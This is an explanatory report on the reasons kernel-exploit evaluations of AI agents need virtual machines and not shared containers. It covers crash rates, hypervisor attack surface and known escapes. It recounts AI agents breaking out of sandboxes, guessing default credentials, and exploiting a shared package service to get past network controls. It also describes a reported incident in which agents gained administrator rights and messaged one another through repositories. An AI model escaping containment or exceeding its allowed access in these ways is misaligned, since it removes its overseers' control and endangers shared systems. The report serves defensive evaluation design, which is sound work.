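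In the first hours of July 20, responders shut down six groups of containers that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts, and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew were compromised. It also began a full rebuild of the cluster, including the database and storage, which was sensible because an attacker with administrator rights can leave ways back in that are hard to find one by one.

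The same day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. It also required every workload in the affected research environment to use a microVM sandbox, and at first it denied them all outbound network access. It cut the environment off from Artifactory and later removed Artifactory from it. By July 23, OpenAI had shut down all known workloads that used the family of research models behind most of the Hugging Face attack, though on July 29 it found and stopped one more version.

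The microVM requirement gives each task its own kernel, but that alone would not have prevented the July 19 takeover, because the agents exploited the kernel that Artifactory ran on. Removing Artifactory and restricting the network did more to block that route.

OpenAI's longer-term plan requires virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted model code throughout its research infrastructure, with separate network controls around the sandbox and around the cluster. OpenAI will isolate, restrict or replace any service that this code can still reach. It is also adding sensors on hosts to detect privilege escalation, and a tool that lets responders stop all runs of a given evaluation at once.

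## Why can a kernel-exploit task not be run safely in an ordinary container?

Evaluators cannot safely run a kernel-exploit task in an ordinary container because the container shares the host's kernel. The task requires the agent to exploit a bug in an operating-system kernel, so the agent would have to attack the kernel that confines it. If it succeeded, it could take over the host. Failed attempts could crash the host and interrupt every other task running there.

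Evaluators might still want to use containers because containers need fewer computing resources than virtual machines. Nakata and Otsuka (2020), in *Evaluation of vulnerability reproducibility in container-based Cyber Range*, compared the two for security exercises and found that containers needed less than a tenth of the memory, processor time and storage.

### The argument

A task that requires an agent to exploit a particular kernel bug needs a running kernel with that bug, and a container image cannot supply one. Nakata and Otsuka made some of their images by copying the files from two deliberately vulnerable virtual machines. They left out the boot directory, where Linux normally stores its kernel, because containers don't need it. The target bug must therefore be in the host's kernel, and code in the container must be able to reach it.

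Solving the task then gives the agent some power over the host's kernel, and how much depends on what the evaluator counts as a solution. In ExploitGym and SandboxEscapeBench, the agent has to get a flag from outside its sandbox, so every solution is an escape. KEX-bench, the benchmark by Jang and colleagues, requires only a primitive. In 15 of its 25 Linux tasks, the agent only has to read the address of the kernel's code or a value in the kernel's memory. An agent that stopped there would not control the host.

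But nothing prevents the agent from going further. Jang and colleagues classify the bug as an out-of-bounds read in only three of those 15 tasks. The other 12 use kinds of bug that often let an attacker corrupt memory as well. In the remaining ten Linux tasks, the agent must overwrite kernel memory or redirect the kernel's execution, which are the usual ways to take over a machine.

The host's kernel enforces all of the container's limits, so an agent that controls the kernel can remove them. A correct solution to most kernel-exploit tasks therefore compromises the host, or comes close to doing so, even if the agent follows its instructions exactly and means no harm. The evaluator then has to rely on the agent's good behaviour, which the container was supposed to make unnecessary.

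Running the task in a container also makes scoring unreliable. KEX-bench checks solutions by reading the kernel's log, looking up the kernel's true address, and using a custom kernel module that plants secret values in memory. Jang and colleagues run each attempt in a clean virtual machine, so an agent that tampered with these checks could falsify only its own result. With containers, the evaluator would have to load the module into the host's kernel, and one successful agent could falsify the results of every task on the machine.

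### What failed attempts cost

Marchand and colleagues found that agents often broke their own sandboxes when they had up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Each model in the table made 90 attempts at SandboxEscapeBench.

| Model | Failed attempts | Failures in which the sandbox stopped responding | Median point at which it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 (100%) | 16% of the way through |
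| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 (65%) | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 (63%) | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 (47%) | 5% |

Marchand and colleagues scanned the failures of all five newer models they tested and found 75 broken sandboxes. In 57 of them, the container or the software running it had failed but the virtual machine underneath still worked. In the other 18, the whole virtual machine had stopped responding, typically after a kernel exploit. Each attempt ran in its own virtual machine, so these crashes ended only the attempts that caused them. On a shared host, each crash would have stopped every other task as well.

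The five models crashed the whole machine in at least 18 of their 450 attempts, or 4%. Only a third of the benchmark's tasks concern the kernel, so if all 18 crashes happened in those tasks, their crash rate was 12%. The true rates could be higher because the scan covered only failed attempts, and an agent may also crash the machine after capturing the flag.

Marchand and colleagues saw no such crashes in their original runs, which used older models and 2.5 million tokens. They suggest that each step carries a small risk that adds up over a long run, and that weaker models rarely got far enough to attempt the dangerous exploits. If so, crashes will become more common as models improve and evaluators allow longer runs.

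Even a low crash rate matters when many tasks share a kernel. Suppose an evaluator runs 40 tasks at once on one host, and each has an independent 2% chance of crashing the kernel. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%, and a crash interrupts all 40 tasks. If the crash comes before any task has finished, the evaluator loses an average of about 22 tasks per batch, compared with 0.8 if each task had its own kernel. At a 4% crash rate per task, the chance of an interruption rises to 80%.

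Rerunning the tasks carries the same risk. At the 2% rate, the evaluator would need more than two full runs on average to get one without a crash. Kernel tasks also need repeated runs because a single run is a poor guide to what the model can do. Jang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on their 25 Linux tasks five more times, giving it a program that demonstrated each bug. It solved between 8 and 13 tasks per run, but 21 at least once.

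In some tasks, even a correct solution disrupts the kernel. In the six KEX-bench tasks about redirecting kernel execution, the checker picks a random address, and the agent succeeds if the kernel's log shows a fault at that address. Linux sometimes kills the process that caused a fault and keeps running. On a shared host, this could be worse for the evaluation than a crash, because the other agents would continue on a kernel with damaged memory and the evaluator might not know which results to discard.

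An exploit attempt can also use up the machine's memory or disk space. Nakata and Otsuka found that this slowed or stopped only the virtual machine responsible, whereas a container with default settings slowed or stopped the entire host. Docker's resource limits can prevent much of this, but they don't stop a container from crashing the kernel.

### One host runs one kernel version

*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark in which agents attack simulated networks, ran all its experiments on one server. The containers all used the server's kernel, Linux 5.15.0-161, whatever their images contained. Sharing a kernel is fine for tasks about web applications or weak passwords, because the vulnerable software is in the image.

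Different kernel-exploit tasks need different kernels. One SandboxEscapeBench task uses Linux 4.4.1 and another uses 4.8.1, while Dirty Pipe became exploitable only in version 5.8. Jang and colleagues build a vulnerable kernel for each of their 20 Linux bugs, which affect versions in the 5.x and 6.x series. They also have 20 Windows tasks, which need a kernel that a Linux host doesn't have.

Using one old kernel with many useful bugs for every task could make some tasks easier or harder, because kernel exploits can depend on a specific build. Restarting the host with a different kernel for each task is also possible, but the tasks would then have to run one at a time.

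Some settings apply to the whole machine as well. For example, all containers on a host share the same random kernel address until the next restart. If one agent found the address and left it where others could read it, the others would not have to find it. ExploitGym compares results with address randomisation on and off, and those two sets of runs could not share a host. KEX-bench changes its planted values every time the machine starts, to prevent agents from hard-coding answers, but several tasks on a shared host would have the same values.

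Neighbouring tasks could also make the exploit harder, because their activity makes the layout of kernel memory less predictable. An agent that shares a kernel with 39 others, all trying to manipulate that memory, will probably find the same task harder than an agent with its own kernel, so its score would partly depend on how busy the host was.

### A vulnerable kernel usually has other bugs

Developers fix many bugs in each kernel release, so a kernel old enough to have the intended bug usually has others. During development of SandboxEscapeBench, models exploited unintended bugs in two tasks. In the eBPF task, Claude Opus 4.5 used Dirty COW instead of the intended bug. In the task about raw network packets, which needs one of the benchmark's most complex exploits, a model found and used an easier eBPF bug in the same kernel.

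Marchand and colleagues fixed the second problem by building the kernel without the eBPF interface. In the eBPF task, they removed one of the container's capabilities to block the route that Opus 4.5 had used. A newer kernel might also have worked, because developers fixed Dirty COW in version 4.4.26 and the eBPF bug only in 4.4.110. On a shared host, the evaluator could make such kernel changes only if no other task or host software needed the removed feature or the older version.

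A current kernel can have the same problem. In an early run of OpenAI's system for finding kernel bugs, agents reported 200 successful root exploits. Human reviewers found that 20 of the exploits used a different zero-day from the one OpenAI had assigned, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI then tightened the agents' instructions and added an independent check that each exploit uses the assigned bug.

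Wang and colleagues found that when agents in ExploitGym captured flags through unintended bugs, they had usually come across a more useful flaw near the intended one. More rarely, an agent decided that the intended bug was impossible to exploit and looked for a new one elsewhere.

Most of these examples happened in virtual machines, which don't prevent unintended solutions. But a virtual machine lets the evaluator remove an extra bug from one task without affecting the rest, and it limits the damage when an agent finds a bug the evaluator missed. With a shared kernel, the evaluator would have to predict every bug an agent might use against the host.

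### Why hardening does not solve the problem

The usual ways to protect a host are to patch its kernel and restrict its containers. Patching the kernel removes the bug that the task depends on. Container restrictions that block the exploit also make the task impossible, and any that allow it leave the host exposed.

Eight of the 20 Linux bugs in KEX-bench are in the kernel's firewall code, which a default Docker container normally can't use because it lacks the capability to administer a network. With Docker's defaults, agents would probably fail most of these eight tasks however skilled they were. Granting the capability would let them attack the host's own firewall code.

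Loosening the settings for only one container still puts the others at risk. An evaluator could keep strict settings on 39 containers and relax them for the one that needs the firewall code. The strict settings would still restrict the 39 agents, but they would not protect those agents' work if the agent in the relaxed container took control of the shared kernel.

The evaluator could instead let the agent trigger the bug and try to block the final steps of the takeover. In 2018 Lin and colleagues blocked those steps with a small check on requests for new privileges, which stopped all 11 exploits they tried. Later exploits bypassed such checks. An evaluator who relied on this kind of check would be assuming that the agent could not find a way around it, which is part of what the test is meant to find out.

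Agents also need tools that are too dangerous to provide on a shared kernel. Jang and colleagues give agents a kernel debugger and a version of the kernel that reports memory errors in detail. On a shared host, a full kernel debugger would let the agent read and change the kernel directly, without an exploit. Without such tools, the agent would get little information about why an attempt failed, and the task would be harder.

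Ordinary containers are a weak barrier even when nobody has deliberately left a bug in the kernel. Marchand and colleagues cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which warns that kernel-enforced separation between containers is generally not a strong security boundary by itself. The centre recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with container restrictions inside it.

### Four possible ways around the problem

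An emulated machine inside a container supplies a separate kernel. ExploitGym packages its environments in containers only for convenient distribution, and it starts a virtual machine for each connection to a kernel target. The task may look like an ordinary container task from the outside, but the intended exploit attacks the virtual machine's kernel.

An agent that writes and tests its exploit in an ordinary container can still attack the host's kernel from there instead of attacking the target. Agents sometimes attack kernels that are not their targets, as SecurityWeek reported of the July 2026 incident at OpenAI.

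**A disposable host** supplies a separate kernel only if each task gets its own host. The evaluator can then give the agent a container on a fresh machine, let it take over that machine, and delete everything afterwards. SandboxEscapeBench works this way, with a virtual machine as the host. The evaluator has to assume from the start that the machine is compromised, so the scoring software, other tasks' answers and any valuable credentials must be kept elsewhere.

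Deleting the disposable host later limits the damage, but if several tasks share it, a takeover or crash can still affect all of them while it is running.

The security company Bugcrowd made a similar distinction in its advice on Copy Fail. It said that a dedicated host or virtual machine for each customer contains the damage, but listed microVM services such as Firecracker as unaffected because their workloads share no host kernel. In a kernel-exploit task, only the host is unaffected, because the evaluator has deliberately put a vulnerable kernel inside the virtual machine.

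An evaluator could keep the host's kernel fully patched and load a small kernel module with a planted bug. This lets the evaluator choose the bug without needing an old kernel, and it leaves the agent fewer unintended bugs to use.

Planting a bug in a kernel module does not protect the host, because a module runs as part of the kernel and has the same access to the machine. One SandboxEscapeBench task gives the container permission to load modules, so the agent can write one that reads the host's files. An agent that exploited a planted memory-corruption bug could gain similar control, so loading the module would make a patched host vulnerable. The module is a reasonable choice inside a virtual machine, but it changes what the task measures, because a bug in a small module is probably easier to find and understand than one spread across several parts of the Linux kernel.

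The evaluator could write an ordinary program that imitates a vulnerable kernel and reveals the flag when it receives the right input. This is as safe as any other container task, because the agent never has to attack a real kernel. But to give comparable results, the program would have to reproduce the timing problems, unpredictable memory and uninformative crashes that make real kernel exploits difficult.

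Results from KEX-bench suggest that a simple simulation would overstate an agent's ability. In their main test, Jang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a program that already demonstrated each bug, and it still failed to produce the required primitive in 13 of the 25 Linux tasks. A simulation that tested only whether the agent could trigger the bug might count many of those failures as successes. Such a simulation could still show whether an agent understands a type of bug, as long as the evaluator doesn't present the result as a measure of skill at exploiting kernels.

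### How earlier benchmarks handled kernel exploits

Nakata and Otsuka concluded in 2020 that organisers should leave kernel vulnerabilities out of container-based exercises. They ran security scanners and attacks against vulnerable systems in both containers and virtual machines, and 99.3% of the results matched. But the attacks targeted software such as web servers and file-sharing services, not the kernel.

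Later benchmarks for AI agents also left out kernel vulnerabilities, usually without explanation. *AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) has 33 tasks built from Docker containers. Eleven use real vulnerabilities from 2014 to 2024, none of them in the kernel. The tasks about gaining root rely on weak passwords, wrong file permissions and a bug in sudo, a program for running commands as another user. Sudo comes with the container image, so a container can reproduce that bug. The benchmark uses a real vulnerability only if it has a public exploit in Metasploit, a popular hacking toolkit. This rule doesn't explain the absence of kernel bugs, because Metasploit has kernel exploits too.

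*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) also uses Docker for its simulated networks, but several of its challenges come from VulnHub, a site that distributes vulnerable virtual machines. A Docker version of such a machine would have the original kernel's bugs only if the host's kernel had them too. The benchmark's list of techniques includes gaining root through sudo but no kernel exploits.

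Other researchers used virtual machines but still did not test kernel exploits. In *LLMs as Hackers*, Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023) wanted a strong boundary around their attacks on Linux, and noted that virtual machines would let them include kernel bugs such as Dirty COW without compromising the host. Yet all 12 of their test cases involve configuration mistakes or exposed passwords. They chose these because they thought help with configuration mistakes would be more useful, not because of containment. Their earlier research had found that professional testers often search for such mistakes by hand, whereas tools often detect software with known bugs automatically.

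One of those 12 cases would be dangerous in a container even without a kernel bug. The attacker's account has permission to control Docker, which is enough to become root on the machine where Docker runs. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (2026) reused all 12 cases, each in its own virtual machine, and added no kernel exploits.

*Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (Isozaki, Shrestha and colleagues, 2024) used 13 VulnHub virtual machines because they were free and other researchers could download the same ones. The paper does not mention kernel isolation as a reason, so the choice is weak evidence that Isozaki and colleagues considered containers unsafe.

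Wang and colleagues compared ExploitGym with 11 earlier security benchmarks for AI agents, none of which covered the kernel. The three benchmarks from 2026 that include kernel exploits (ExploitGym, KEX-bench and SandboxEscapeBench) all run the vulnerable kernel in a virtual machine. This fits the argument against ordinary containers, but most of the earlier authors never explained why they left the kernel out. They may have preferred tasks that were easier to build, or that the models of the time had some chance of solving.

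## How are kernel-exploit tasks run instead, and what risks remain?

Evaluators run kernel-exploit tasks in virtual machines, so each attempt attacks a kernel that nothing else depends on. SandboxEscapeBench and ExploitGym both do this, and the VMs add little overhead compared with the resources an agent already needs. Hypervisors can have bugs, but the network is probably the more immediate risk. On July 9, 2026, an agent at OpenAI that had taken over the VM around its sandbox reached the internet through a service that many sandboxes shared.

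### Two working designs

For each attempt at SandboxEscapeBench, Marchand and colleagues create a VM, put the flag in its file system and start a container inside it, so the VM is the container's host. The harness runs outside the VM and passes the agent's commands to the container. An agent that escapes the container can read the flag, but it is still inside the VM, and the hypervisor separates it from the machine that runs the harness.

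According to the paper's abstract, the layer that holds the flag has no known vulnerabilities. That can't be true for most of the kernel tasks, because their containers share the VM's deliberately outdated kernel. The design actually requires a hypervisor with no bug that the agent can exploit.

In ExploitGym, the agent writes its exploit in a Docker container that holds the target kernel's source code, a compiled copy of the kernel and a script for starting it. The target runs separately, in a new VM that starts each time the agent connects.

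ExploitGym's hypervisor combines KVM and QEMU. KVM, part of the Linux kernel, uses the processor's virtualisation features to run a VM's code directly. QEMU, an ordinary program, simulates the VM's disks, network cards and other devices.

Inside the VM, the exploit starts in a sandbox made with nsjail, a Google tool that restricts a process's namespaces, capabilities and resource use. The flag is on a separate simulated disk, which the agent can read only by gaining kernel-level privileges that apply outside the sandbox.

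In ExploitGym, the agent works in a container, and the paper describes no separate VM around it, so the agent could attack the host's kernel from there. SandboxEscapeBench avoids this gap by running all of the agent's commands inside a VM.

An evaluator could close the gap by putting the workplace in a VM too. The agent would then need to start a VM inside that VM to test its exploit on the target kernel before connecting. Not every machine supports this, which is called nested virtualisation.

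### One task from start to finish

An ExploitGym kernel task starts with the choice of kernel. For each bug from Google's kernelCTF programme, Google supplies the compiled kernel, the exact source version and the build settings. Google's crash-finding system, syzbot, supplies much the same. Wang and colleagues confirmed that each syzbot bug still occurred when its kernel was combined with the files they use for the kernelCTF tasks. This protects the result from differences between builds.

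Running the target on a separate kernel also protects the host, which can stay fully patched while the target runs a vulnerable version. But a recent bug may be present in both kernels, so evaluators should check that the host is not vulnerable to the exploit they are asking for.

Next, the evaluator boots the VM with address randomisation and user namespaces switched on or off, and the environment generates a new flag. Starting from a clean VM protects the attempt from anything an earlier agent left behind. The new flag prevents an agent from succeeding with an old one, but it doesn't help if the agent can compute the new flag, as agents at OpenAI could in July.

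The agent has to escape from nsjail inside the VM. Without nsjail, a successful exploit would be weaker evidence of skill. The VM protects everything outside the task. If the exploit crashes the target's kernel, the agent can ask a controller program to reset the target, and other attempts continue. The controller also needs careful protection because it has to accept requests from an agent that is attempting exploits.

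The scoring program should then compare the submitted flag with the correct one outside the VM, without relying on any program inside it, because an agent that controls the VM's kernel can make those programs give false answers. The judging agent then checks that the exploit used the intended bug.

Finally, the evaluator destroys the VM, which removes altered files, corrupted cached pages and any back door in the kernel without anyone having to find them. Destroying the VM cannot undo what the agent has already sent elsewhere, such as a file in a shared package cache or a message to another agent.

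### What a separate kernel costs

Ordinary virtual machines typically take seconds to start. Amazon built Firecracker, its software for running microVMs, to reduce start time and memory use. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) reported in *Firecracker* that a microVM could start running application code in less than 125 milliseconds and added less than 5 megabytes of memory overhead. One host could create up to 150 microVMs per second.

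More recent descriptions give similar start times. *Tracekit Box* (2026) presents a sandbox that runs each agent job in its own Firecracker microVM. The paper gives start times in the low hundreds of milliseconds, but it cites earlier work for this figure and does not report a new measurement.

Those times depend on using a small kernel. The one that Agache and colleagues recommend leaves out almost all drivers, and Ubuntu's standard kernel took about 900 milliseconds longer to start. An evaluator can't use a trimmed kernel if it leaves out the part that contains the bug. Firecracker also can't boot arbitrary kernels. This may be why ExploitGym uses QEMU, though Wang and colleagues give no reason. With the same small kernel, QEMU took about twice as long to start as a Firecracker process that had been set up in advance.

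Startup time hardly matters for a long evaluation. ExploitGym gives each agent two hours, so a VM that took a minute to boot would use less than 1% of the time. Startup time matters more when an agent repeatedly crashes its target and has to wait for each reset.

Memory is a larger overhead, but the hypervisor accounts for little of it. In tests by Agache and colleagues, Firecracker used about 3 megabytes per VM on top of the VM's own memory, and QEMU used about 131. That difference matters to Amazon, whose customers run functions that need as little as 128 megabytes. But ExploitGym gives each agent's container 8 gigabytes, so QEMU's 131 megabytes would add less than 2%.

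Most of the overhead of using a VM is the memory it takes from the host and keeps until the task ends. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) describes how an agent's VM is nearly idle while it waits for the model, then suddenly needs much more memory when a tool runs. The host's memory use rises with each peak and stays high afterwards. The paper's system returns unused memory to the host sooner, which reduced memory use by 34% to 45%, depending on which of three coding agents was running. The agents took 1% to 5% longer. The sample was small, with one recorded run of each of six tasks per agent.

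Kernel-exploit tasks could not easily use this system. It changes how the VM's kernel allocates memory, which could change how difficult an exploit is. It also assumes the harness runs inside the VM, where an agent that took over the kernel could interfere with the harness. And it saves memory by swapping idle data to disk, which Agache and colleagues advise against because of the risk of leaks between VMs.

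The number of tasks that fit on a machine depends mainly on what each agent needs. Wang and colleagues limited each agent's container to 4 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. If each core means one of the processors that the operating system sees, and the agents do not share them, their three types of machine could hold the following numbers:

| Machine | Processors | Memory | Agents that fit |
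|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Google Cloud machine | 96 | 384 GB | 24 |
| Larger Google Cloud machine | 288 | 1,080 GB | 72 |
| AMD server | 384 | 768 GB | 96 |

The target VMs need processors and memory too, so the real numbers would be somewhat lower. On both cloud machines, processors run out before memory does, which leaves at least 7 gigabytes per agent for a target VM. On the AMD server, the agents' containers alone would use all the memory.

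Amazon fits hundreds or thousands of microVMs on one server, partly because it promises customers up to ten times the resources the server has. This works because unrelated customers rarely all need their full share at once. Agache and colleagues warn that several workloads from the same application behave more like a single workload, so an evaluator who runs many copies of the same task should be cautious about overcommitting a server in this way.

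Most cloud machines are already VMs, so starting another VM inside one requires nested virtualisation, which the cloud provider has to support. When the inner VM needs its hypervisor, the processor first hands control to the outer hypervisor, which passes the request on. Operations that involve the hypervisor, such as disk and network access, therefore tend to be slower.

Evaluators can avoid nested virtualisation by renting whole physical servers, as Amazon does for Firecracker. They can also request a separate cloud VM for each attempt, which Marchand and colleagues tested on Amazon's cloud. ExploitGym's Google Cloud machines are VMs, so any kernel targets that ran on them needed nesting.

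### How much smaller the hypervisor's interface is

The main argument that VMs are safer than containers is that they let untrusted code reach less of the host. Code in a default container can make 250 or more system calls to the host kernel, while code in a VM can reach only simulated devices and a limited set of processor operations. Firecracker, for example, simulates a network card, a disk, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller, and its disk code is about 1,400 lines long.

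*SideKernel* (2026), which describes a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs, makes this argument but adds that security also depends on how well a particular product implements the design. QEMU and Firecracker differ a great deal in this respect:

| | Firecracker | QEMU |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | About 50,000 | More than 1.4 million |
| Simulated devices | A handful | More than 40 |
| System calls to the host | Limited to 24 | Can need up to 270 |

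These figures are from Agache and colleagues (2020). The last row counts calls that the hypervisor's own program makes. An agent in the VM cannot make these calls directly, but they matter if it takes over that program. Amazon runs Firecracker in a further sandbox, so an agent that took over Firecracker would still be limited to those 24 calls and a short list of device-control requests. Operators can sandbox QEMU too, but they have to leave more calls open.

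Both programs also rely on KVM, which had about 120,000 lines of code in 2020 and runs inside the host's kernel. An agent that exploited a bug in KVM could take over the host's kernel directly, even if the program that simulates the devices is small.

Agache and colleagues cite a study which found that only 3% of kernel bugs were in frequently used code. In their experience, that code overlaps heavily with the parts of the host's kernel that a hypervisor uses. If so, the parts of the kernel that a VM can reach indirectly have fewer bugs than their size suggests. This supports the claim that VMs are safer, but it does not show how likely an escape is, because attackers need only one bug and it may be in rarely used code.

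An agent in an ordinary VM sandbox would often have to exploit the VM's kernel before it could attack the hypervisor effectively, because the kernel controls what most programs can send to the simulated devices. Kernel-exploit tasks remove this protection, because the evaluator supplies a vulnerable kernel and asks the agent to take it over. An agent that succeeds can then send the hypervisor any malformed request.

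Firecracker's record is encouraging but limited evidence of its security. By 2020, Amazon was using it to run code from hundreds of thousands of customers and handle trillions of requests a month. But presumably few of those customers were trying to escape, and Amazon employees wrote the paper that reports these figures. SandboxEscapeBench doesn't test Firecracker's resistance to escape either, because Marchand and colleagues excluded hypervisor escapes from the benchmark.

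### Known hypervisor escapes

Both researchers and criminals have found ways to escape virtual machines. VENOM, which the security company CrowdStrike disclosed in 2015, was a bug in QEMU's simulated floppy-disk controller. Hardly anyone still needed floppy disks, but disabling the simulated drive did not always remove the faulty code. VENOM is a good reason to simulate as few devices as possible. Firecracker, for example, has no floppy-disk controller.

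In 2021 Felix Wilhelm of Google's Project Zero described an escape that a smaller set of devices would not have prevented, because it used a bug in KVM's own code for supporting nested virtualisation on AMD processors. Evaluators who let agents start VMs inside their own VM therefore expose additional hypervisor code to them. In March 2025 Broadcom fixed three bugs in its VMware products that attackers were already using and that could together allow an escape.

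AI models have begun to find bugs of this kind. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found one in a program for running VMs, but Anthropic did not name the program. Like Firecracker, the program was written in a language designed to prevent memory errors, but the bug still let a VM write to memory outside its own. The model failed to turn the bug into a working exploit.

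That failure is little reassurance, given how quickly models improved at exploiting kernels during 2026. Evaluators should patch hypervisors as promptly as kernels and keep other projects off machines that run these tasks.

### Leaks through the processor

VMs on the same machine share the processor's caches and other internal parts. Code in one VM can sometimes detect what another is doing by measuring how quickly these parts respond. Such leaks are called side channels, and the best-known attacks that use them are Spectre and Meltdown. A hypervisor cannot block these leaks completely because they come from the hardware.

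Agache and colleagues recommend that operators keep the host kernel's protections switched on and stop processor cores from running two threads at once. They also advise against swapping, sharing files between VMs, and merging identical pages of memory. Amazon takes all these precautions for its public cloud services, but Agache and colleagues accept that operators in less demanding settings may skip some to improve performance.

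Switching off the second thread on each core of ExploitGym's AMD server would cut the number of processors from 384 to 192. At four processors per agent, the server would fit 48 agents instead of 96. Throughput would fall by less than half, though, because each remaining processor would have a core to itself and would do more work.

For most evaluations, side channels are a smaller concern than a hypervisor escape because they generally reveal data without giving the attacker control of the host. An agent might learn a password or another attempt's flag, but a flag is worthless once its attempt is over. Keeping long-lived keys off the machine removes most of what would be worth stealing.

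### Default credentials and network access

An agent doesn't need to exploit a hypervisor if it can log in to the machine outside. Marchand and colleagues created their VMs with Vagrant, a tool whose default password and private key are public. During development, one model tried common usernames and passwords until a combination worked. Another recalled that the default key existed and where to download it.

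Both models used these credentials to get from the container into the VM, so neither left the outer sandbox. Marchand and colleagues then turned off password logins and had Vagrant replace the key whenever a VM started. The same mistake on the machine that runs the VMs would let an agent bypass the hypervisor.

The model that downloaded the key could do so because containers in SandboxEscapeBench have internet access. A VM alone does not stop an agent from attacking other people's computers.

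ExploitGym restricts the network more tightly. Each agent's traffic goes through a proxy that allows connections only to approved sites, mainly for installing Ubuntu and Python packages and tools for building the V8 browser engine. This blocks most direct attacks on outside systems. However, the proxy handles requests from every agent, so a bug in it could let any of them get past the network restrictions.

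In its July 2026 test of Copy Fail, Red Hat also ran a command to send a process's environment variables, which often include passwords and keys, to another server. The microVM stopped Copy Fail but not the data transfer, a network filter stopped the transfer but not Copy Fail, and using them together stopped both.

Red Hat's test is better evidence about networks than about hypervisors. Copy Fail could not alter even the microVM's own cached copies of its files, because of how the microVM received those files from the host. Red Hat therefore did not test what an attacker who controlled the VM's kernel could do next.

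### What happened on July 9

An agent can get past a VM-based sandbox without escaping the hypervisor, as happened at OpenAI. According to OpenAI, an agent working on ExploitGym gained root in the VM around its sandbox on July 9, 2026, and a second agent independently did the same later that night. When the second agent then tried to reach the internet, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it, but it got around them by exploiting Artifactory, the shared package service.

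The agents had root inside the VM, not on the machine that ran it, so the hypervisor may have worked as intended. OpenAI did not report the event as a hypervisor escape. It also does not say whether the agents used a kernel bug to get from the sandbox to the VM, so the event is not clear evidence of a kernel exploit.

The network controls blocked an agent that had root in its VM, which suggests that OpenAI enforced them outside the VM. Evaluators should also enforce network controls there, because an agent with root can switch off any restriction that the VM's kernel enforces. However, OpenAI's controls had to leave Artifactory reachable.

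Taking over the VM may not have been necessary. Other agents had already reached the internet through Artifactory on July 8, and OpenAI does not say that they had root in a VM. A stronger hypervisor would probably not have stopped them. Ten days after the second agent got out, agents used Artifactory to reach a host's kernel.

OpenAI now prohibits high-risk workloads from reaching the internet even indirectly, except through a service that provides cached copies of internet content for specific tasks. It is also adding controls to stop a compromised workload or service from changing its own network restrictions. But several workloads can reach this cache, so it could have the same weakness as Artifactory.

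Many kernel-exploit tasks probably don't need such a service. The evaluator can install the compiler, debugger and other tools before the attempt, then allow the agent's workspace to connect only to its own target and the controller that resets it.

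## When is a patched and hardened container enough?

A patched and hardened container is usually enough when the agent is unlikely to exploit a kernel bug and would gain little by taking over the host. A typical example is a maths or coding test on a machine with no other projects and no valuable credentials. For hacking tests with a strong model, evaluators should use a virtual machine even if the task doesn't involve kernels, because the agent may attack the host anyway. The OpenAI agents that exploited CVE-2026-53362 in July 2026 attacked a host that was not their target.

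A patched and hardened container can be enough only when the task does not ask for a kernel exploit. If the task does ask for one, hardening would either block the task or leave the host exposed.

### The dispute over containers as a boundary

Engineers often say that containers are not a security boundary. *Container Security*, a set of Portland State University course notes, calls them a "convenience boundary". *Containers Are a Security Boundary (some assembly required)* (Gravi, 2026) describes the saying as "technically defensible but practically sloppy". Gravi accepts that a kernel exploit can escape a container where it would not escape a VM. But he thinks people who repeat the saying mean that containers are weaker than VMs, and then wrongly conclude that hardening is pointless. In his view, a hardened configuration provides the strong isolation between mutually distrusting parties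 that Docker's defaults lack.

Gravi recommends a simple configuration in which the operator runs the container as an ordinary user, makes its file system read-only, drops every capability the software doesn't need, and stops programs from gaining extra privileges when they start. He argues that running as an ordinary user is in one way better than mapping the container's root to an unprivileged user on the host, because with the mapping an attacker can still be root inside the container and read or change everything there.

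Gravi's examples don't fit his argument very well. He names three bugs to show that kernel exploits can cross the boundary, but two of them were in runc, and Docker's defaults blocked the third, CVE-2022-0492. Copy Fail, which Theori had disclosed three weeks before he wrote, would have been a better example. None of his recommended settings would have protected the cached files that containers share.

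Security companies argue the opposite. In September 2026, the AI security company Depthfirst declared that containers are no longer a security boundary, Cybernews reports. Depthfirst argues that AI finds kernel bugs faster than Linux distributions can deliver patches, and that attackers with few resources can now have a model write an exploit as soon as a bug becomes public. Its own example was CVE-2026-80521, a use-after-free bug that lets code in a container gain root on the host. The bug is in Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. Ordinary software depends on them, so an operator can't simply block them.

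Edera's *The Shared Kernel Is the Real Problem in Container Security* instead bases its argument on how containers are designed, since one serious bug in the shared kernel can defeat every isolation feature. Edera sells separate kernels, and Depthfirst benefits from alarm about vulnerabilities. Docker now sells microVM sandboxes and promotes them over containers for AI agents. These interests are reason to check the companies' claims, but Gravi doesn't dispute the basic point about the shared kernel.

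The main disagreement is about how often an attacker in a hardened container will have a kernel bug to use. *Do Containers Still Contain?* argues that the time a skilled specialist needed to write a container escape used to limit how often anyone used one, and that AI tools have largely removed that limit.

The same kind of container can be a good barrier against one kernel bug and a poor one against another. Red Hat's *Fragnesia and friends* describes a test in which an engineer ran the Fragnesia exploit in a standard container on OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes. The exploit failed almost immediately, even though the kernel was vulnerable. Red Hat's *A practical look at what happens when kernel bugs meet containers* describes a similar test of Copy Fail and concludes that the default controls probably don't stop it.

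Years ago, LWN reported the kernel developer James Bottomley's complaint that the debate over containers and hypervisors lacked facts and that people needed a way to measure security. One recent scale scores each layer of a sandbox from 0 to 4. The chief executive of the software company Coder recommends it in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* and argues that good configuration would have changed the outcome at OpenAI. The scale gives namespaces and seccomp a 3 because a process cannot undo them once the kernel has applied them. That reasoning holds only if the kernel is intact, so the score can't settle a dispute about kernel bugs.

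### What official guidance recommends

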